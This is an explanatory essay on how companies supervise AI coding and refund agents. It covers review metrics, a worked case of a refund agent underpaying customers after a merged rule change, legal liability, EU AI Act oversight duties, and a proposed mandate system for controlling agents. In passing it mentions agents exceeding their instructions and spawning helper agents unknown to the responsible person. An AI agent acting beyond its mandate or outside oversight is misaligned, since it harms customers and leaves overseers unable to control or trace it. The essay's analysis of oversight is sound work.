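A company can't realistically drop metrics altogether, because it has to decide somehow whether its agents are worth the money. Amazon still uses them, and Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company revised its guideline for software engineers in October. A velocity metric is less dangerous if a company also tracks figures that get worse when people stop checking the agents' work.

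### Five measures of supervision

Review coverage is the easiest metric to collect, but it must exclude bots. At the company that He and colleagues studied, coverage that included bot reviews would have looked healthy while human coverage was falling. Reviewers can inflate coverage by approving changes they haven't read, and authors can inflate it by bundling several changes into one pull request so that one approval covers them all.

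Review time per change should show when reviewers approve code without reading it, but the usual records don't contain it. He and colleagues could measure only the time from the first human review to the merge, which was about 20 percent longer for AI-written changes. This figure includes hours when nobody is reading, such as a night spent waiting for a reply. A tool that records how long the code is open on screen comes closer, but it also counts time when the reviewer has stepped away. Longer reviews aren't always better, since they may mean that the code is confusing.

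The share of pull requests approved without comment depends on whether the company counts all pull requests or only those that people reviewed. At He and colleagues' company, silent approvals stayed at about 50 percent of all pull requests but rose from about 56 to 69 percent of those that people reviewed. Only the second calculation shows that reviewers were commenting less. A target of zero would make no sense, because some changes need no comment and reviewers could meet the target by typing "looks good" or asking an AI tool to write a comment.

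Time from error to detection is a measure of whether checking works at all. It is the equivalent, for finished work, of the delay before an alarm reaches a person. However, it includes only errors that somebody has found. If the shop's agents make ten errors in September and people find three of them within two days, the average at the end of the month is at most two days, because the other seven don't have a detection date yet. A team can keep the figure low by never looking for old faults, or by dating an error from the first complaint instead of the release. Planted faults avoid both problems, since the shop knows when it planted them and how many there are.

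Cost of correction covers the work that a mistake causes. The 12-cent fault affected about 840 refunds over three weeks. At three minutes each, correcting them would take the support desk 42 hours, on top of the engineer's time. The missing €10,000 is not part of this cost, because the shop owed it to customers anyway. A team can hide the cost of correction by recording repairs as new features or by leaving out other departments' hours. Serious failures need to be reported separately. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week, which no count of merged changes would show.

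He and colleagues show that a company can track human coverage and silent approvals over two years, and that both get worse as the load grows. They didn't test whether changes that got a fuller review had fewer faults, or measure detection time or the cost of correction. They recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, decide in advance which changes can skip a person, and monitor the code that people no longer read. These proposals are sensible, but He and colleagues haven't tried them. Anthropic has tested planted dangers in an experiment with paid testers, but on permission requests rather than finished code.

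### A scorecard for the shop

Suppose the shop never plans which changes its reviewer should read and just lets the work pile up. Its monthly figures could look like this:

| Measure | Before the agents | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 400 | 800 |
| Median cycle time | 20 hours | 16 hours |
| Reverts | 8 (2%) | 16 (2%) |
| Changes a person reviewed | 360 (90%) | 560 (70%) |
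| Reading time per reviewed change | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Reviewed changes approved without comment | 40% | 70% |
| Median time from error to detection | 3 days | 9 days |
| Staff time spent correcting errors | 30 hours | 90 hours |

The head of payments would probably show the directors the top three rows, where output has doubled, changes go live sooner and the revert rate is steady. In the other rows, 240 changes a month now go out unread, up from 40, while total reading time has risen only from 108 hours to 112. Total time spent on corrections has tripled while output has doubled, so the average change now causes more repair work.

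Even so, 70 percent coverage may be more than the shop needs if all 240 unread changes are page layouts. A reviewer who reads every payment change and a random sample of the rest could supervise the agents better while covering only 48 percent of changes. The directors should therefore ask for separate figures for code that handles money or customer records. If coverage of that code has slipped from 100 to 85 percent, they should address the drop before treating the 800 changes as a success.

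Someone other than the engineer should compile the scorecard, because the top row measures the engineer's own speed. It also helps if nobody's bonus depends on the lower rows. Reviewers who lose money for approving work without comment will write more comments, but probably won't write better ones.

A team whose agents pay invoices could use much the same rows, replacing pull requests with invoices paid and including supplier complaints among the ways it finds errors. The studies of output stages and review loads cover only software, so how far this team's figures would shift is unknown. The team may also have less data. GitHub automatically records who approved a change, when, and with what comment, but a payment system may record only the payment. The team would need to start logging its checks before it speeds up the agents, or it would have nothing to compare the new figures with.

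## Who answers when an agent does harm

Suppose the shop now lets a refund agent decide customers' claims and send the money. The agent follows two rules on return postage. Customers who have changed their minds pay it, but the shop pays when the goods are faulty, as EU law requires. The engineer asks the coding agents to simplify the refund rules, and one of them merges the two into a single rule that deducts €6 from every refund. The reviewer, who has six hours to review 40 changes, approves this one after nine minutes. The refund agent then underpays about 50 customers a day for three weeks. By the time the support desk notices, 1,050 customers are owed a total of €6,300.

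The head of payments owns the refund process but never set up a daily check on refund amounts. The operations director set a target of 800 merged changes a month, knew the reviewer couldn't keep up, and turned down a request for a second reviewer.

Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, usually to pay compensation or a penalty. Here the shop is liable as a company and owes its customers the €6,300. The customers don't have to find out which employee or agent made the mistake.

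Inside the organisation, the head of payments must answer for the failure as the named owner, despite never having seen the change.

Moral responsibility depends on what people knew or should have known, and on what they could have done about it. The operations director probably bears the largest share, and the engineer and the head of payments bear some too.

Small changes to the facts can separate the three further. If the head of payments had hidden the review backlog from the operations director, much of the moral responsibility would move to the head of payments, but the shop would still owe the same €6,300.

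### The company's legal liability

The refund agent can't owe anyone money, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It also isn't an "agent" in the older legal sense of someone who can act for another person and bind them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus on this under the common law, the judge-made law in countries such as Britain and the United States. Some scholars disagree, and one compromise is to apply more of the law of agency as an AI system becomes more autonomous. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that it may be hard to hold a founder who staffs a company with AI agents liable in this way for what they do.

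These difficulties matter less when a company deals directly with its own customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's staff later told Moffatt that this wasn't allowed. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the resulting small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

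Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). The chatbot was part of the airline's website. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

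The decision is a modest precedent, though it is often cited in discussions of AI. Hedley (2024), who opened the same email discussion, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Still, the tribunal didn't need to identify the employee who wrote or approved the chatbot's answers. The shop's customers would have an easier case than Moffatt, because they are owed the money under the sale and wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

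Liability is harder to assign when several companies are involved, or when the victim has no contract with any of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two American cases that test the liability of AI suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a claim proceed in July 2024 that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. In November 2026, the State of California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. The *Mobley* ruling didn't establish liability, and California's allegations were new when Blycha and colleagues wrote.

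They also report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, has left an important question open. Companies whose agents deal with one another can agree by contract who pays for which mistakes, but it's unclear how that agreement affects claims in negligence or vicarious liability when several agents cause the harm.

### The oversight duties in the EU AI Act

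The EU AI Act leaves compensation to other laws. It requires companies to arrange human oversight in advance, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The duty has two parts. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

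- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and detect faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must then assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this wording. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

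A reviewer with nine minutes per change arguably lacks "the necessary support", but Article 26 sets no minimum time and lets deployers organise their own resources. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight and assume it is enough. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has the training or authority to do it.

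The split between the two companies also causes trouble. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act makes the provider carry too much of the burden of preventing over-reliance and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. The operations director's target is part of that context, and the provider of the refund agent's model can't control it. A duty to keep people "aware" of a bias is also hard to enforce.

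These duties don't yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products regulated by the other EU laws listed in Annex I.

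Even then, most of the agents discussed so far will probably fall outside them. The law firm ECIJA explains in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) that the Act covers AI agents, although it never defines the term. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive. The list covers certain uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Writing a shop's code, paying its suppliers and refunding its customers aren't on it.

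The same task can be high-risk in another setting. Under the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, an AI system that a public authority uses to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits is high-risk. An AI tool that the shop bought to judge its reviewers' performance could also be high-risk, because managing workers is one of the listed uses. The shop would then have to give its reviewers more legal protection from that tool than it has to give its customers from the refund agent.

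In the draft, the European Commission says that adding a person to the process doesn't change a system's classification, although human involvement can help to show that the system does only narrow or preparatory work, which may exempt it. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so an employer couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third write the rejections.

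### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how people can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

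One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Many later accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the panel's designers had given them no direct indication of the valve's position.

The shop's reviewer is in a similar position. The pull request described a tidier version of the refund rules, and all the tests passed. To spot the error, the reviewer needed to know why faulty goods had their own rule, and that reason was in the support desk's policy, not in the code. Finding it could easily have taken more than nine minutes, and 39 other changes were waiting. Yet the reviewer's name is on the approval, so anyone who starts investigating from the bad change will reach the reviewer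 first.

Besides being unfair, the crumple zone keeps the shop from learning anything about its targets or staffing, because the shop already has someone to blame. If it only disciplines the reviewer, the next reviewer faces the same 40 changes the following morning.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. One who approved the change without opening it would deserve some blame, as would one who had known for weeks that nine minutes was too short and told nobody. But the shop should make it easy to report a lack of time, so that reviewers don't have to choose between approving changes they haven't properly checked and letting the queue grow. It could add a "not properly reviewed" option to the review screen. Choosing it would send the change back to the head of payments, who could delay it or accept the risk.

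### The case for naming one person

Spreading the blame too widely can mean that nobody acts. If the reviewer, the engineer, the operations director and the supplier all share the blame, none of them may call the customers, and each can wait for another to pay for a daily check on refunds. A person who knows beforehand that they will have to answer for any harm has a reason to ask for that check.

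After the 2008 financial crisis, it was difficult to hold senior British bankers to account because so many decisions had been collective. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, firms must assign specific responsibilities to named senior managers and record who has which. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of the area where the breach occurred for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post.

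The rules don't single out AI agents, but one case shows how they apply when a supplier provides the technology. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a related company had built, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. The regulators held the bank and the manager responsible separately, and neither decision depended on finding the programmer who made a particular mistake.

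The "reasonable steps" standard suggests a way to name a responsible person without creating another crumple zone. The firm chooses the person before anything goes wrong, gives them real powers, and holds them accountable for how they use those powers. An online shop has no such legal duty but can copy the arrangement. Singapore's framework also recommends that organisations divide these duties in advance. But if the shop named its head of payments as owner without giving them the power to delay a change or pay for a check, it would only have made a more senior person the crumple zone.

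### Who could have known and changed what

These cases suggest that accountability should follow authority over the process. In the refund case, there are five candidates:

| Person or company | Could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | That one rule had replaced two, and that nine minutes was too short | The decision on this change, but not the number of changes |
| Operator (the engineer) | Why there were two rules, by asking the support desk | The request, the tests and the coding agents' permissions |
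| Process owner (the head of payments) | That refunds had dropped by €6, by checking them daily | Which changes needed a longer review, and whether the refund agent kept running |
| Executive (the operations director) | That there were more changes than one person could read | The target and the number of reviewers |
| Supplier of the model | How often its model mishandles instructions of this kind | The model, its warnings and its default limits |

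The reviewer was closest to the fault but had the least power over the conditions. Holding the reviewer accountable might make reviewers read more slowly and carefully for a while. It would also encourage them to reject anything unfamiliar, or to write comments that protect them later.

The engineer is a stronger candidate. The request to simplify the rules was vague, and one question to the support desk would have exposed the problem. The engineer could also have asked for a test in which a customer returns a faulty kettle. Most of this was possible that day and would have taken minutes. But the engineer has no say over how the shop checks refunds after release, and so should answer only for the request and its tests.

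The head of payments could have caught the fault without understanding the code. A daily comparison of what customers were owed with what they received would have revealed it on the first day, when it had cost about €300. Nobody else on the list had both a reason to run that comparison and the authority to stop the refund agent.

The operations director didn't know about the postage rule and had no reason to. But the director did know that the reviewer had more work than time to do it, which made some undetected fault likely, even if nobody could predict which one. In a related legal argument about directors, Blycha and colleagues say that a company can't use its agent's unpredictability as a defence, because there are enough published cases of agents exceeding their instructions to make that unpredictability part of the foreseeable risk.

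The supplier knows the model best, but it knows nothing about the shop's postage. It would deserve much more of the blame if it had changed the model without notice and the new version misread rules that the old one followed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the many laws that providers of agents face. That directive covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss such as a refund that is €6 short, so the shop would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

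The principle works fairly well here, but it has two weaknesses. First, people can keep their authority while avoiding the knowledge that goes with it. An operations director who never asked about the review queue would have a better excuse than one who did, unless accountability also covers what someone in that post should have asked. Second, authority increases toward the top. The operations director could have overruled everyone else, but if the director were blamed for every fault for that reason, the head of payments would have little reason to check the refunds.

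The shop should make the head of payments accountable for the refund process, with the power to exempt refund changes from the monthly target. The operations director would answer for the target and the staffing. If the head of payments objects to the target in writing and the director keeps it, accountability for that decision moves to the director. An insurer or a hospital could divide responsibility in the same way, since the argument depends only on who controls targets, staff and checks.

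### Tracing a payment to a person

To find out how one customer lost €6, the shop would have to follow a chain of records backwards:

1. The payment record gives the amount and the number of the refund agent's decision.
2. The decision record gives the customer's claim as the agent received it, the model that the agent ran on and the version of the rules that it followed.
3. The repository shows which pull request created that version, which coding agent wrote it and who approved it.
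4. The coding agent's brief shows what the orchestrator asked for.
5. The orchestrator's record contains the engineer's original request, in the engineer's own words.
6. The permission records show who allowed the new rules to go live without a further check.

Each record needs a reference to the one before it, and one missing reference can end the search for who is responsible. An orchestrator may start a helper agent for a few minutes and delete it when the job is done. Unless the helper's record survives and names the agent that started it, nobody can tell whose task it was doing. Shared accounts cause the same problem, as do records that the agents can edit.

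Responsibility is harder to trace when one company's agent acts on instructions from another's. Blycha and colleagues describe a bank's payments agent that takes instructions from a customer's treasury agent. The digital keys the agents exchange show that each may connect to the other's systems and what it may technically do there. They don't show how much the customer authorised its agent to spend, because that limit is in a document neither agent can read. If the two companies later dispute a payment, neither has a record linking the payment to the customer's authorisation.

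A complete chain of records can still mislead. All six records in the refund case lead to the people who worked on the change, not to the operations director. The director's target and refusal of a second reviewer would be in an email or meeting minutes. If agents' logs are detailed but management decisions go unrecorded, the reviewer will therefore tend to get more of the blame. The shop should keep its targets, staffing decisions and list of changes that can skip review as carefully as it keeps the agents' logs.

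The approval in the third record shows only that someone using the reviewer's account clicked a button at a certain time. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, yet a log of those sessions would have looked like an orderly series of human decisions. Blycha and colleagues accept that their own system doesn't prevent people from approving something without any evaluation, but such an approval is "recorded and attributable to the person who gave it". They compare this to the way the law treats anyone who signs a document. That comparison is less fair to a reviewer whose employer allowed nine minutes than to someone who had time to read the document.

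Better evidence of judgment would include what the reviewer saw on screen, how many other changes were waiting, what questions the reviewer asked and how often the same person rejects a change. None of this is conclusive, and collecting some of it means monitoring staff closely. The number of changes waiting is the least intrusive measure and perhaps the most useful, because it reflects on the employer as well as the reviewer.

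### Writing the decision down in advance

Blycha and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, think better logs won't be enough. They argue that agents act too quickly and do too much for the person legally responsible for them to keep up, and that this already strains accountability when one person has one agent. They contrast an agent with a child, whose parent can supervise at the child's own speed, and with a company, which acts through people who fear punishment and learn from it. An agent may start other agents that the responsible person has never heard of. That person is penalized after the event, and the penalty has no demonstrated effect on what the agent does next.

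They base this on the speed of agents and don't measure how many a person can supervise. They are clearly right that a person can't approve every action at a company with as many agents as Anthropic. But legal responsibility has never required that. The shop answers for every charge its checkout makes overnight, even though nobody is watching. The comparison with companies overlooks how much of their work already passes through ordinary software without a person at each step. Agents' behaviour is harder to predict than that software's, so it is harder to decide beforehand what they may do.

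The proposed remedy is to make that decision anyway and have software enforce it. A company would list each agent in an independent register that ties it to an identified legal person. It would then write a mandate, a legal document that software can also read, setting out what the agent may do. Before each action, a program outside the agent's control would check the mandate and allow the action, refuse it, pass it to a central system, or escalate it to the responsible person. If the person approved, the program would carry out exactly the action described. If the company withdrew an agent's authority, every helper that got its authority from that agent would lose it too.

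Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to someone who sets the prices at which a computer should buy and sell shares, and who then answers for the trades. Deciding in advance is a sensible way to extend one person's reach, and it lets that person make the decision they are accountable for when they have time to think.

It would help the shop only if the mandate covered the error. A mandate that limited refunds to €200 each would have allowed all 1,050 wrong refunds. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses don't constrain anything they omit. A clause requiring full refunds for faulty goods would have stopped the error at the first payment. To write it, the head of payments would have had to remember the exception that the engineer forgot. That is more likely if the two write separately and the support desk reads the mandate before it takes effect.

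There is no evidence yet that the design reduces harm. Blycha and colleagues describe its protections as design claims that still need a formal specification. They are running simulations to compare agents under the system with agents under existing controls, but report no results. The system also works mainly among companies that register their agents and refuse to deal with unregistered ones, so the first companies to join would gain little when dealing with outsiders.

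There is demand for a way to assign responsibility when an agent does harm. An Australian parliamentary committee reportedly cited the Medicare case in October 2026 when it called for proper accountability, and three British researchers reportedly told their government that security controls "do not define who is responsible for an agent's actions".

The head of payments could sign a one-page mandate for the refund agent this week, without waiting for a national register. It would list what the agent may pay, which rules nobody may change without asking the support desk, and who can switch the agent off. The shop's ordinary payment software could enforce the simpler limits. The page should also state how many changes one reviewer is expected to read in a day, and the operations director should sign next to that number.
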